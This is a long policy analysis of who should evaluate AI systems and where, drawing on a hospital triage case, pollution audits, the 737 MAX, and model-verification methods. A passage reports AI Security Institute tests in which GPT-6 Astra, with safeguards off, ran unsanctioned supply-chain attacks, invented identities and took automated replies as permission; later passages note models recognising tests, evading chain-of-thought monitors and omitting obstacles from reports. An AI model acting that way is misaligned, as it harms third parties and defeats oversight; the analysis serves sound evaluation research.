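A large company could afford to review all 100,000 flags from the first screen. At 15 minutes each, this would take about 14 people working for a year. But they would review about a thousand innocent people for every malicious one, and would probably become careless. With 298 flags, they could spend a day on each applicant, calling the employer and asking a government agency whether it knew of a problem.

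The penalty for being flagged matters as much as the number of flags. Anthropic said Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. That rate would be intolerable if each trigger closed an account, but the user got an answer from a weaker model instead. Anthropic then loosened the safeguards for Opus 5 and expected about 85% fewer interventions than with Fable 5, SecurityWeek reported. Opus 5 is allowed to search source code for flaws but refuses to write attacks. A developer can block particular requests without interfering with most of its customers.

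The illustration overstates how well the screen would work against real criminals, who would learn what it checks for, use stolen identities or take over an honest customer's account. Some would hide their purpose and try to get what they wanted through ordinary requests. The one malicious user who gets through may also be the most skilled, so a developer still needs to monitor people who have passed the screen.

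Strict identity checks therefore make most sense for the few capabilities that could cause severe harm and that the developer can still withhold. The developer is best placed to decide who gets access to these, because it can compare the customer's stated purpose with later use and withdraw access. It would need the host to confirm who is paying, the government to warn it about particular applicants, and the deployer to name the staff who will use the model. The nurse in Melbourne wouldn't need to go through these checks, because the hospital already knows who she is and its login is enough for a triage assistant.

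## Who pays the examiner and who answers for a failure

Checks on AI can be done by the developer, by outside examiners or in the country of use. Supporters of these arrangements disagree first about accountability. Each arrangement changes who pays the examiner and who has to answer when a check fails. AI audits are too new to have much of a record on either point. Better evidence comes from an experiment with pollution audits in India and from the investigation of two air crashes.

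### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an Indian state, introduced yearly audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution three times a year and reported to the plant and the state regulator. To prevent some of the obvious problems, the court required auditors to hold a certificate, which they could lose for a false report, and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row.

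These safeguards failed. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that cost about 40,000 to do in full, according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*. Many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They took 473 plants in the state's two most populous industrial regions and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

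- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the one it got.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, which the researchers had raised for the study.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, on unannounced visits.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

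Among the plants that kept the old system, 29% of audit reports falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. For particulates, auditors reported that 7% of these plants broke the limit, but 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more accurate under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from using better auditors.

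The plants then polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, and they had good reason to, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the study, it had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants. Accurate audits would probably have achieved less if the regulator had not acted on them.

The researchers tested the changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that each depends on the others. If nobody repeats the readings, a plant can bribe an auditor on a flat fee. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still helps an auditor win business. In January 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking, according to 3ie, an organisation that supported the study.

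OpenAI chose its embedded evaluators much as the Gujarat plants chose their auditors under the old system, though this is no evidence that the evaluators would falsify anything. A dependent evaluator is more likely to drop an awkward line of inquiry or soften a sentence, which is harder to detect than a false reading. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. They also call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors.

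A central fund would be affordable. Ten audits a year at the second of Brundage and colleagues' four levels would cost about $1 million each, or $10 million in total. Having a second team repeat a fifth of the work would raise that to roughly $12 million. This is slightly more than the annual budget of CAISI, the American testing office, but a levy on the leading developers could easily cover it.

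Random assignment would be harder for AI evaluation than it was in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms did the same job in the first year of the study. The few qualified AI evaluators have different skills, and a lottery might send Goodfire, which analyses the inside of models, to review a company's incident procedures. Repeating an evaluation is also less conclusive than repeating a pollution test. Two people who sample the same waste pipe with the same equipment should get similar numbers, but one skilled team may bring out an ability in a model that another misses. A regulator that cut an auditor's pay after every disagreement would sometimes punish the better team.

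The lesson transfers more easily to a product like the Melbourne triage assistant. Suppose the Australian software firm had hired the cheapest auditor, who certified the assistant after skipping half the tests. The hospital would have had no way of knowing. If the health department had repeated a sample of the tests on the same old triage notes, it could have shown that the certificate was wrong without proving that anyone had lied. But it would first have had to decide how many missed heart attacks were acceptable, because a triage tool has no equivalent of Gujarat's legal limits on pollution.

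### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both cases a faulty sensor set off MCAS, new software that pushed the nose down. Each aircraft had two such sensors, but Boeing had let MCAS act on a reading from only one. Most pilots didn't know the software existed.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, had certified the aircraft in 2017. It delegated part of this work to "authorized representatives", Boeing employees allowed to confirm on the agency's behalf that designs met its requirements. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) documents several times when these employees failed to give the FAA important information. In 2016 one of them raised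 concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation, both of which were later central to the crashes. Colleagues dismissed the concerns or didn't investigate them thoroughly, and nobody passed them on to the FAA.

Boeing also knew that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, with a result the pilot called catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing had no legal duty to share the test results.

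FAA managers sometimes overruled their own experts at Boeing's request, so delegation doesn't explain everything. In a draft internal survey, 43% of the FAA employees who responded thought the agency delegated too much to industry. The Democratic staff who wrote the committee's report had political reasons to be hard on the agency, but they drew heavily on Boeing's own emails and test records. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had followed the rules, which the staff took as evidence that the rules were inadequate.

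Other countries had long followed the FAA's judgement on which aircraft were safe. After the Ethiopian crash, on Sunday 10 March, many of them stopped waiting for it. Dates for most of the decisions appear in Associated Press' *Which countries have grounded the Boeing 737 MAX jets* (2019):

- **Monday:** China grounded its 96 aircraft.
- **Tuesday:** Australia banned the aircraft, the European Aviation Safety Agency grounded it across the EU, and India followed late in the day.
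- **Wednesday:** Canada closed its airspace to the aircraft, and then the FAA grounded it too. Mexico acted that night.

Britain had also acted by Wednesday morning. Fortune (2019) described the British and Australian decisions as a break with convention, and the Washington Post's *China taking lead to ground Boeing 737 MAX 8 signals challenge* interpreted China's order as a challenge to American authority in aviation.

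The regulators applied different burdens of proof. The European agency grounded the aircraft because "it cannot be excluded" that the two crashes had similar causes, while the FAA kept it flying until new information pointed to similarities. For the Melbourne hospital, the European approach would make more sense after a suspicious death. Nurses assessed patients before they had the assistant and could do so again that afternoon, so a mistaken suspension would do little harm compared with a second death.

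The comparison with AI is imperfect. FAA approval was compulsory, and the agency could order the aircraft grounded. No American testing office has similar authority over AI models to delegate to a developer's staff. OpenAI's embedded evaluators are more independent than Boeing's representatives because they work for other organisations, but they can't refuse a certificate.

Crashes are also hard to miss, and everyone knew which aircraft had crashed. A death in a waiting room may look like ordinary misfortune unless someone compares the assistant's advice with what happened to its patients. A regulator could also keep the 737 MAX out of its airspace without seeing Boeing's software, as Australia did even though none of its own airlines flew the aircraft. A regulator could suspend a triage tool in the same way, but it could hardly stop people from running an open-weight model on thousands of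 private computers.

### Rules for the application builder alone

Australia might decide to regulate only the software firm, which knows far more about the assistant than the American developer does. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to show how such a rule could make the product less safe. The simplest version of their model has two firms, a developer and an application builder, and goes through five steps:

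1. A regulator sets a minimum level of safety for the developer's model, the builder's finished product, or both.
2. The firms agree how to split the revenue.
3. The developer chooses how safe to make its model.
4. The builder sees that choice and decides how much safety to add. Either firm can walk away, and then both earn nothing.
5. The product goes on sale and the firms divide the revenue, which rises with the product's safety.

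Safety is a single number: b₀ for the developer's model and b₁ for the finished product. Each firm's costs grow with the square of what it contributes, so every further improvement is more expensive than the last. If the developer gets a share s of the revenue, the profits are:

- Developer: s × r × b₁ − c₀ × b₀²
- Builder: (1 − s) × r × b₁ − c₁ × (b₁ − b₀)²

Here r is the revenue for each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set the two firms' costs. In their worked examples, Laufer and colleagues set all three to 1. If the firms also split the revenue equally, the formulas give these results:

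| Minimum safety required | Developer contributes | Builder adds | Product's safety | Developer's profit | Builder's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Builder: 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Builder: 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Developer: 0.5; builder: 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A minimum of 0.49 for the builder lets the developer stop contributing, even though the firms would have reached 0.50 without it. The builder must then reach 0.49 by itself or leave the market, and it stays because a tiny profit is better than none. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some weak minimum will backfire in this way whenever both firms get a share of the revenue.

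A strict rule for the builder doesn't reduce safety, but in this example it leaves the builder with no profit. With suitable rules for both firms, the product is safer and both earn more than they would without regulation. The firms couldn't get this result through a promise alone, because the builder moves last and would gain by doing less than it had agreed to. This may be one reason some companies ask for regulation.

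In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer suggests that if restaurants had to inspect every ingredient and their suppliers had no duties, the suppliers might relax their own controls. Similarly, in the Melbourne case, the developer might stop testing its model on medical questions because the software firm had to test the assistant anyway. If a fault then killed a patient, the firm would answer for it, even though the developer might have prevented it more cheaply.

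This result is theoretical, and Laufer cautions that the model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law. The model assumes that the regulator can measure safety and always enforces its rules. It leaves out lawsuits, which could give a developer a separate reason to keep investing.

The developer's size also matters. One with customers all over the world wouldn't redesign its model because of an Australian rule on triage, though it might drop work that only hospitals needed. Real safety also has several parts, some of which only one of the firms can supply. The software firm, for example, can add a warning for chest pain but can't correct a flaw in the model's training. The result is most useful as a warning against a lenient rule that applies only to builders. A regulator may not know that its rule is lenient, because it can't observe what the firms would have done without one.

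Until Europe's postponed rules for high-risk uses such as triage take effect, its regulation falls more heavily on AI developers than on the companies that build products with their models. In a numerical example with one developer and three builders, Laufer and colleagues found that regulating only the developer made all three products slightly safer, while regulating the builders as well improved the safety of the least safe product more.

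### Who would answer for the death in Melbourne

The dead man's family would probably start with the hospital, the only organisation in the chain they had dealt with. Reed and colleagues would keep primary responsibility with the organisation that uses the AI in its regulated work, but would also hold companies further up the chain responsible according to what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. Holding one party solely responsible would make it liable for matters it could neither see nor change.

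Who answers for a failure depends on what went wrong. The table lists four possible faults. Courts in different countries would treat them differently, so the last two columns are only a rough guide.

| Fault | Who could have prevented it | Who would probably be sued | What someone would have to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| An update made the model worse at reading short notes | The developer, by warning its customers; the software firm, by retesting | The hospital, then the firm and the developer | That the old version would have rated the man as urgent |
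| The software firm's filter removed the words "jaw pain" | The software firm | The hospital, then the firm | What the nurse typed and what reached the model |
| The hospital let the assistant reorder the queue without a nurse's review | The hospital | The hospital | That a nurse would have noticed the symptoms in time |
| Each part worked as intended but the combination failed | The firm and the hospital, by testing the whole system | All of them, each blaming the others | That one of them should have foreseen the problem |

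A claimant normally has to prove the case, but other people hold most of the evidence. The developer may be the only one with the old version of the model, and its records may be in California. Asking the model to explain itself wouldn't help much because, as Reed and colleagues point out, its explanation need not reflect how it reached the answer.

The last fault in the table is the hardest for the family. Legal responsibility for a machine's failure generally depends on whether someone could have foreseen the risk and what precautions they took. Reed and colleagues cite an argument that many AI errors are unforeseeable unless the system can be explained. If a court accepted that, the family might lose even if everyone agreed the assistant was wrong.

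A legislature could reverse the burden of proof for companies that don't keep records. A developer that couldn't produce the version in use on the day of the death would then have to show that its model was not to blame. This would give developers a strong reason to keep old versions and logs, but it might also lead some to forbid medical use in their contracts. The hospital would then lose the tool or use it without the developer's support.

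Fines could serve some of the same purposes without anyone having to prove what caused the death. A regulator could fine the developer for failing to announce the update, or the hospital for removing the nurse's review. Australia's planned regulator would mainly cover the developer. In Lyon, the hospital could also be in breach of its own duty to oversee the assistant once the EU's postponed rules apply.

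Insurance affects both who pays for a failure and who pays the examiner. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments buying AI require the leading developers to have explicit cover for AI-related risks. An insurer might be a better client for an auditor than the developer, because the insurer would lose money if the auditor missed a problem that led to a costly claim. Insurers can also limit their losses by refusing to cover AI at all, and some have already asked regulators about exclusions.

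### Government examiners with secret tests

Suppose the US National Security Agency tests a new model on its classified benchmark and finds that the model's hacking ability is below the threshold for special treatment. A criminal then uses the model to shut down the Melbourne hospital's computers. The agency could perhaps have prevented this with a better benchmark, and the developer with better safeguards. The hospital might sue the developer, which would cite the agency's finding in its defense. The hospital would have very little chance of winning a case against a foreign intelligence agency, and couldn't find out what the test had covered.

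The FAA was also a public examiner that got something badly wrong, but outsiders could investigate it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure received about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA and others, held five public hearings and heard from numerous whistleblowers. It could check the agency's actions against published rules. A congressional committee with security clearances could examine the NSA's benchmark too, but the hospital would have to trust whatever summary the committee released.

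Secrecy probably also makes an examiner more lenient. A developer knows when the agency has wrongly held back its model and can complain to the White House, but outsiders may not find out for months that the agency wrongly cleared one, and then only if someone can trace an attack to that model. After a disaster, officials would instead feel pressure to be stricter, because they would fear blame for the next one.

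Repeat tests like those in Gujarat could help even here. A second office with security clearance could rerun a random sample of the agency's tests and publish how often it got a different result, without revealing any questions. The second office would also need to write some tests of its own, because if both offices used the same benchmark, they would miss the same problems. The agency would need to record its threshold before seeing any scores, so that an inspector could later check whether the agency had changed it.

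## Whether a check done in one place holds for what runs in another

An examiner with no financial interest in the result can still test a different system from the one the Melbourne hospital uses, so verification is the second point of dispute about where checks belong. One good evaluation at the developer could serve every country if the tested system matches the one in use closely enough. Otherwise, someone further down the chain has to test again, or at least confirm what is running.

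### How the system in use can differ from the tested one

Neumann and Singh list many components that can alter a model's behaviour after training, and different organisations control them. Between an evaluation in California and a patient in Melbourne, the triage assistant could change in at least five ways:

- The developer releases a later version, and the host switches to it.
- The host compresses the weights. It can store each number less precisely (quantization) or remove some of the numbers (pruning), which makes the model cheaper to run. A compressed copy might agree with the original on nearly every note and differ on a few unusual ones.
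- The software firm rewrites its instructions. A new sentence about not overloading the doctors could lower the urgency of borderline patients.
- The firm or the hospital connects new tools, so a model that could only read a note can now search old records or reorder the queue.
- Someone changes the safeguards, for instance by loosening a filter that blocked too many harmless requests.

A new version of a model can be less safe in some ways than the one before it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and its system card reports "regressions in jailbreak resistance", meaning it was easier to trick into giving help it should refuse. According to Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI adjusted the model's refusals in response. The new model was also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. A hospital that had relied on tests of GPT-6 Astra,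 the September model, would have needed new tests within three months.

Documents about a model go out of date too. OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of health questions, 19 days after publishing them, because it had misconfigured the tests. By the end of September it had also added appendices to Astra's card on two more models and on "dots", agents that run continuously and use Astra. A hospital that had saved the card on launch day would have had the wrong health scores and no information about dots.

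### GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards off

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release and published the results on 28 September. AISI asked Astra to complete a cybersecurity evaluation and used other language models to simulate everything it encountered. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that the testers turned off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block attacks, to see what the model would attempt without them.

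A supply-chain attack reaches a target by corrupting software that the target gets from someone else. Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did in 6.3%. Astra invented identities to deceive software developers, used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, and put malicious code into open-source projects, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). It often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

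These results show that the model will sometimes go well beyond its task if no filter stops it. That matters for anyone who might run it without filters, including OpenAI's own staff and anyone who steals the weights. The safety of the public version therefore depends heavily on its safeguards.

The 29.2% is not an estimate of how often the public version attacks anyone. AISI didn't set out to measure how many attacks the classifiers stop. If they stopped 99 out of 100, for example, Astra would complete an attack in about 0.3% of the same scenarios. The scenarios were also cybersecurity tests resembling recent incidents, and a model working on a nurse's note has much less occasion to attack a software project.

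OpenAI's own honeypot tests, which used decoy targets, had ranked the two models in the opposite order, and OpenAI concluded that Astra was better at staying within its authorised scope. Both results may be correct, because the scenarios differed. But a foreign regulator who had read only OpenAI's results would have worried about the wrong model, at least for situations like those AISI simulated.

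AISI had good reason to use a simulation, because AI agents in one of its earlier cyber evaluations had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". A simulation protects outsiders, but the model may notice it is in one and behave differently. AISI considers this the main limitation of its September results.

In December, AISI published a harder test. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted weakness, in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) again warns that the testers had disabled the safeguards and that the results don't reflect public use with them on.

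The test also differed from real use in ways that made the attack easier. The network had no human defenders, AISI had turned off one of the Windows protections, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). But the models had no human help, and AISI thinks a bigger budget or a person steering them could have improved the results. The test could therefore overstate or understate what a criminal could do with the same model.

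OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. That is a fair point about the public product, but it is less reassuring about stolen weights or a user who gets past the safeguards.

### What queries and internals can show

Query-only (black-box) access is often the best way to find out whether a finished product works. If an examiner sends old triage notes through the hospital's login, the answers reflect the current version, any compression, the firm's instructions and every filter, even if the examiner knows nothing about them.

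Testing a system only from outside is a poor way to find out why something went wrong. Neumann and Singh give the example of a content-moderation service, which looks like one component but may contain a model, several filters, queues for human review and custom settings. A refusal is also ambiguous, because the model may lack the dangerous knowledge or may only be withholding it.

An examiner who has a model's weights can retrain it to see whether a refusal hides an ability. In October 2026, AISI reported on open-weight biological models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked, but its effect might not survive further training. An examiner who could only query the original models might have concluded that the problem was solved.

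But an examiner can't learn from the weights what other companies have built around them. Someone in California who has studied every layer of the model still can't say whether the assistant ranks Melbourne's patients correctly. The hospital's login is better for checking that. Access to the weights is more useful for finding out whether the model could help someone make a weapon if its safeguards failed. To find out whether the company ignored a bad result, an examiner would need access to its records and staff.

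### No failures in 3,000 tests

Suppose the software firm runs the assistant on 3,000 old triage notes and finds no dangerous mistakes. If the assistant makes a dangerous mistake on a fraction p of all notes, and the tests are independent, the chance of 3,000 clean results is (1 − p)^3000. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. If the rate were any higher, 3,000 tests would turn up at least one such mistake more than 95% of the time, so the firm can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 0.1%. Dividing three by the number of tests gives nearly the same answer.

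If the hospitals that use the assistant together assess 200,000 patients a day, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 200 failures a day. The true number might be far lower, or even zero, but the tests can't rule out 200.

| Tests, all without failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures a day at that limit, with 200,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200 |
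| 30,000 | 0.01% | 20 |
| 600,000 | 0.0005% | 1 |

The calculation fails if the tests aren't independent. If the firm had made its 3,000 notes by rewording 300 originals ten times each, the upper limit could be closer to 1%.

It also fails if the tests don't resemble real use. Suppose 2% of real notes contain a local shorthand that the assistant misreads half the time, but none of the test notes do. The assistant could pass all 3,000 tests and still fail on 1% of real patients, or 2,000 a day. More tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem.

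Models can also recognise tests, and OpenAI measured more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, even passing many tests is weak evidence of how it will behave in deployment. This is a bigger concern for an agent that might exceed its instructions than for a triage assistant, which has no obvious reason to treat test notes differently from real ones.

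GPT-5.5 completed no supply-chain attacks in AISI's September results, but AISI had used a smaller set of tests for it, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. A model with no failures in 50 runs, for example, could still have a true failure rate of almost 6%, close to the 6.3% that AISI measured for Sol.

An average failure rate is even less reassuring when someone is trying to cause failures. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. Astra resisted 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 1,000 would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. A real attacker would probably do better, because they could learn from each failure.

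### Proving which model is running

Even an excellent evaluation is useful only if the host runs the model that the examiner tested. A host could save money by secretly substituting a compressed copy. A signed fingerprint, hardware attestation or a zero-knowledge proof could help expose the substitution.

A signed fingerprint is the simplest way to check that a host has the weights that were tested. The examiner runs the weights file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing even one weight changes the string. The examiner adds the string to the test report and signs the report with a private digital key. The host then hashes its own copy, and if the strings match, the two files are the same. At one gigabyte a second, hashing a one-terabyte file takes only about 17 minutes.

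A matching fingerprint doesn't prove that the host uses that file to answer the hospital's requests. It also doesn't cover the instructions, tools or filters, although the software firm could fingerprint those separately. A mismatch is hard to interpret because harmless compression and malicious retraining both change the fingerprint completely.

Fingerprints might also help inspectors check how a developer trained a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal for chips to save copies of the weights at intervals during training and send fingerprints of those copies to a server the inspectors trust. The inspectors could then replay parts of the training to see whether they got the same weights. Researchers have not yet developed a version that is both efficient and provably secure.

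Hardware attestation goes further, because the chip itself provides evidence of what it is running. On NVIDIA's H100, a common AI chip, it works roughly like this:

1. NVIDIA builds secret keys into the chip when it makes it.
2. When the chip starts up, it checks that its basic software carries a valid signature.
3. The chip runs the model in a sealed area, which is meant to keep out even the owner of the machine.
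4. It issues a signed report on its state, and a protected part of the computer's main processor verifies the report.

If the report included the fingerprint of the weights, the hospital could confirm that the sealed area contained the tested model. A developer might also use attestation to prove that it had run a particular safety evaluation and got a particular result, without revealing the weights. The proof would not show that the evaluation was good. It also would not show that the host had sent the hospital's requests to that machine, unless the connection ended inside the sealed area.

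The hospital would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the security of the chip itself. Researchers have repeatedly broken into similar sealed areas on Intel processors, and attackers can sometimes infer secrets from a chip's power use or timing. The initial cost is modest because cloud companies already use this feature to keep customers' data private. It could rise sharply if someone broke the chip's built-in cryptography, because the owner would have to replace the hardware.

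A more immediate problem is that large models run on many chips. Ansari, citing earlier research, reports that the sealed area could not yet extend across several AI chips, though NVIDIA has indicated that it would add this capability. Until then, Ansari considers attestation better suited to limited tasks on a single chip.

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the chip. The developer first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. When a nurse enters a note, the host runs the model and produces a mathematical proof along with the answer. The hospital's software checks the proof, which will almost certainly fail if the host used different weights or altered the answer. The proof reveals nothing about the weights, but it also doesn't show whether the answer is medically right. It covers the software firm's instructions and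 filters only if the firm includes them in the calculation.

Producing such a proof takes far more computing than producing the answer. Ansari cites an earlier judgement that these proofs are too inefficient to verify the training of large models. The alternative in that research is a neutral group of computers that both sides trust, where an inspector could check the work directly. Running a model once takes much less computing than training it, but at 200,000 answers a day, each answer would need its own proof.

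An examiner could require fewer proofs by checking a sample. The host would first record all its answers in a form it couldn't change later, and the examiner would then pick 300 at random and ask for proofs of those. If the host had used a cheaper model for 1% of requests, the examiner would have about a 95% chance of catching it. The recording would have to come first because a host that knew the sample in advance could use the right model for just those 300.

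Fingerprints are ready to use; software companies have long published them so that customers can check their downloads. The other techniques are less developed. In April 2026, Ansari classed cryptographic proof of training and attestation strong enough for regulators as needing research and development, a category for plausible ideas without working prototypes. Regulators therefore had little to try out in 2025 or early 2026.

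All three techniques identify software but don't measure its safety. Even if OpenAI proved that the public version of Astra has exactly the weights that AISI tested, AISI's 29.2% wouldn't apply to it, because the classifiers are separate software.

### Which checks can be done once

When an examiner finds a dangerous ability in a set of weights, the finding applies wherever anyone runs those weights. The developer is the best place for this test, because the test often requires access to the model's internals. Other countries gain little by repeating it if they can trust the result.

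If a test doesn't find a dangerous ability in a model, a later test still might. AISI has shown that agents solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power, so a model that looks safe when tested with little computing power may look dangerous when tested with more. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra almost three months before AISI published evidence that the model could take over the Zero Energy network.

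When a test breaks a safeguard, the result holds at least until someone repairs the weakness, but a safeguard that survives today's attacks may not survive next year's. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique for producing jailbreaks that work against the best-defended systems, which made earlier tests of those systems less reassuring.

| Check | Where it belongs | When to repeat it |
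|---|---|---|
| Whether the model has a dangerous ability | Developer, once for each set of weights | If earlier tests found nothing and better methods appear |
| Whether safeguards block misuse | Developer or host | After new attacks, new versions or changed settings |
| Whether the host runs the tested model | Host | At every update, with random checks in between |
| Whether the assistant ranks patients correctly | Hospital, on the whole system | After any change to the model, instructions, tools or permissions |
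| Whether it is failing in use | Developer, host and hospital together | Continuously |

The last check takes a lot of the developer's compute. OpenAI reports a "significant compute cost" for its monitor on Astra. The chain of thought that the monitor reads is also becoming less reliable as evidence. Astra was less likely than Sol to write down incriminating reasoning, and GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading this kind of monitor in some tests. Developers therefore have to keep testing their monitors as well as their models.

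A monitor in California also can't see that a patient collapsed in the waiting room an hour later. Only the hospital knows that, but one hospital may see too few cases to recognise a pattern. At a failure rate of 0.1%, an emergency department with 250 patients a day would have about one failure every four days, and staff might blame each on bad luck. All the hospitals together would assess 600,000 patients in three days, equal to the largest number of tests in the table above. If the hospitals sent their outcomes to a health department, it could find the problem far sooner than any one hospital could.

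The hospital can also guard against unannounced changes without cryptography. It could keep a few hundred old notes secret, run them through the assistant every week and compare the answers with the previous week's. Some answers would vary by chance, so a few differences wouldn't matter. If many patients moved up or down the list, the hospital could return the decision to its nurses, ask the software firm what had changed, and test the whole system again before relying on it.

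## What border inspection shows

If an Australian regulator wanted to see how a developer had tested a model, it would have to send inspectors to California or trust someone already there. Countries have long had similar problems with cargo, air passengers and medicines, and some inspect them before they leave the country of origin. The table compares four ways of doing this.

| Arrangement | Who inspects, and where | Whose law applies | Who can refuse entry | What the host gets |
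|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-shipment inspection | A private firm hired by the importing country, in the exporting country | The importing country requires the inspection; the firm has no official powers abroad | The importing country's customs | Little, though honest exporters' goods may clear customs faster |
| Container Security Initiative | US officers choose the containers; the host's officers examine them in the host's port | The host's law for the examination, US law for entry | The United States, before loading or on arrival | Equipment, training and shared information |
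| Airport preclearance | US officers, in the foreign airport | US entry rules, within limits set by the host's law | US officers, before boarding | Passengers skip the border queue when they land |
| Foreign drug-factory inspection | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in the factory | US manufacturing standards; the host decides whether the inspectors get visas | The FDA, at the US border | Its factories can sell to Americans |

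### Private inspectors hired by the importing country

In 1990, import duties supplied 23% of central government revenue in the average developing country. An importer could avoid them by understating a shipment's value and bribing a customs officer to accept the figure. In 1985, Indonesia hired SGS, a Swiss company, to inspect shipments before they left for Indonesia. By the end of 2000, 50 countries had tried something similar.

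The inspection firm's agents usually visit the exporter's premises or the port of departure. They check the quantity, value and tariff category of the goods, often seal the container, and report to the importing government. The firm charges about 1% of the value of the goods, which the government pays in most programmes. Customs officers in the importing country still collect the duty and can ignore the report.

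*Integrity for Hire* (Yang, 2008) covers 104 developing countries between 1980 and 2000. Poorer and more corrupt countries were more likely to hire inspectors, so simply comparing them with other countries would have been misleading. Yang measured how each country's revenue changed after inspections began, allowing for its earlier trend and for worldwide changes. Import duties rose by 15% to 30% in the first five years, and the gains were 2.6 times the cost of the programmes.

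Revenue from other taxes barely changed, and the result held when Yang compared only years with the same national leader, finance minister and head of customs. Both findings make it less likely that the pattern came from a new government that was better at collecting taxes. The evidence is still limited, because only 19 of the 104 countries had data from both before and after inspections began, and Yang had no good data on other reforms inside the customs agencies.

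*Can Enforcement Backfire?* (Yang, 2008) examines what happened when the Philippines closed a loophole in its import inspections. The country had inspected shipments from nine places, including Japan and Hong Kong, only if their declared value was at least $5,000, so importers split their goods into smaller batches. In 1990, the government lowered the limit to $2,500 and then to $500. Shipments from all other countries remained exempt, and Yang used them for comparison.

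The share of imports arriving in batches worth between $500 and $5,000 fell by 1.7 percentage points more for the inspected countries than for the others. But the share going to export processing zones, which were exempt from both duties and inspections, rose by 2.7 points more. Yang couldn't rule out that total duty avoidance had stayed the same. Some of the shift may have been legal, for instance if a manufacturer moved into a zone.

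Yang explains the shift with a simple model. An importer who owes duties of T and smuggles a share s of the goods gains:

T × s − c × s² − F

Here F is the fixed cost of a smuggling method, and c determines how quickly its risks and other costs grow. The most profitable share to smuggle is T ÷ 2c. Suppose a method has no fixed cost and a c of 50. An importer who owes 80 smuggles 80% of the goods, and one who owes 40 smuggles 40%. A crackdown then raises that method's c to 100. Another method still has a c of 50 but costs 10 to set up. The smaller importer can't recover that cost, so it keeps the old method and cuts its smuggling to 20%. The larger one pays the 10 and continues to smuggle 80%. The Philippine data fit this account, since the shift was greater for products with higher tariffs and larger import volumes.

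In *Tariff Evasion and Customs Corruption*, Anson, Cadot and Olarreaga estimated that pre-shipment inspection reduced fraud in the Philippines, increased it in Argentina and had no significant effect in Indonesia. Their result for the Philippines doesn't necessarily contradict Yang's, because closing one loophole in a programme is different from introducing the programme. Most other programmes also covered a larger share of imports and left less room for evasion.

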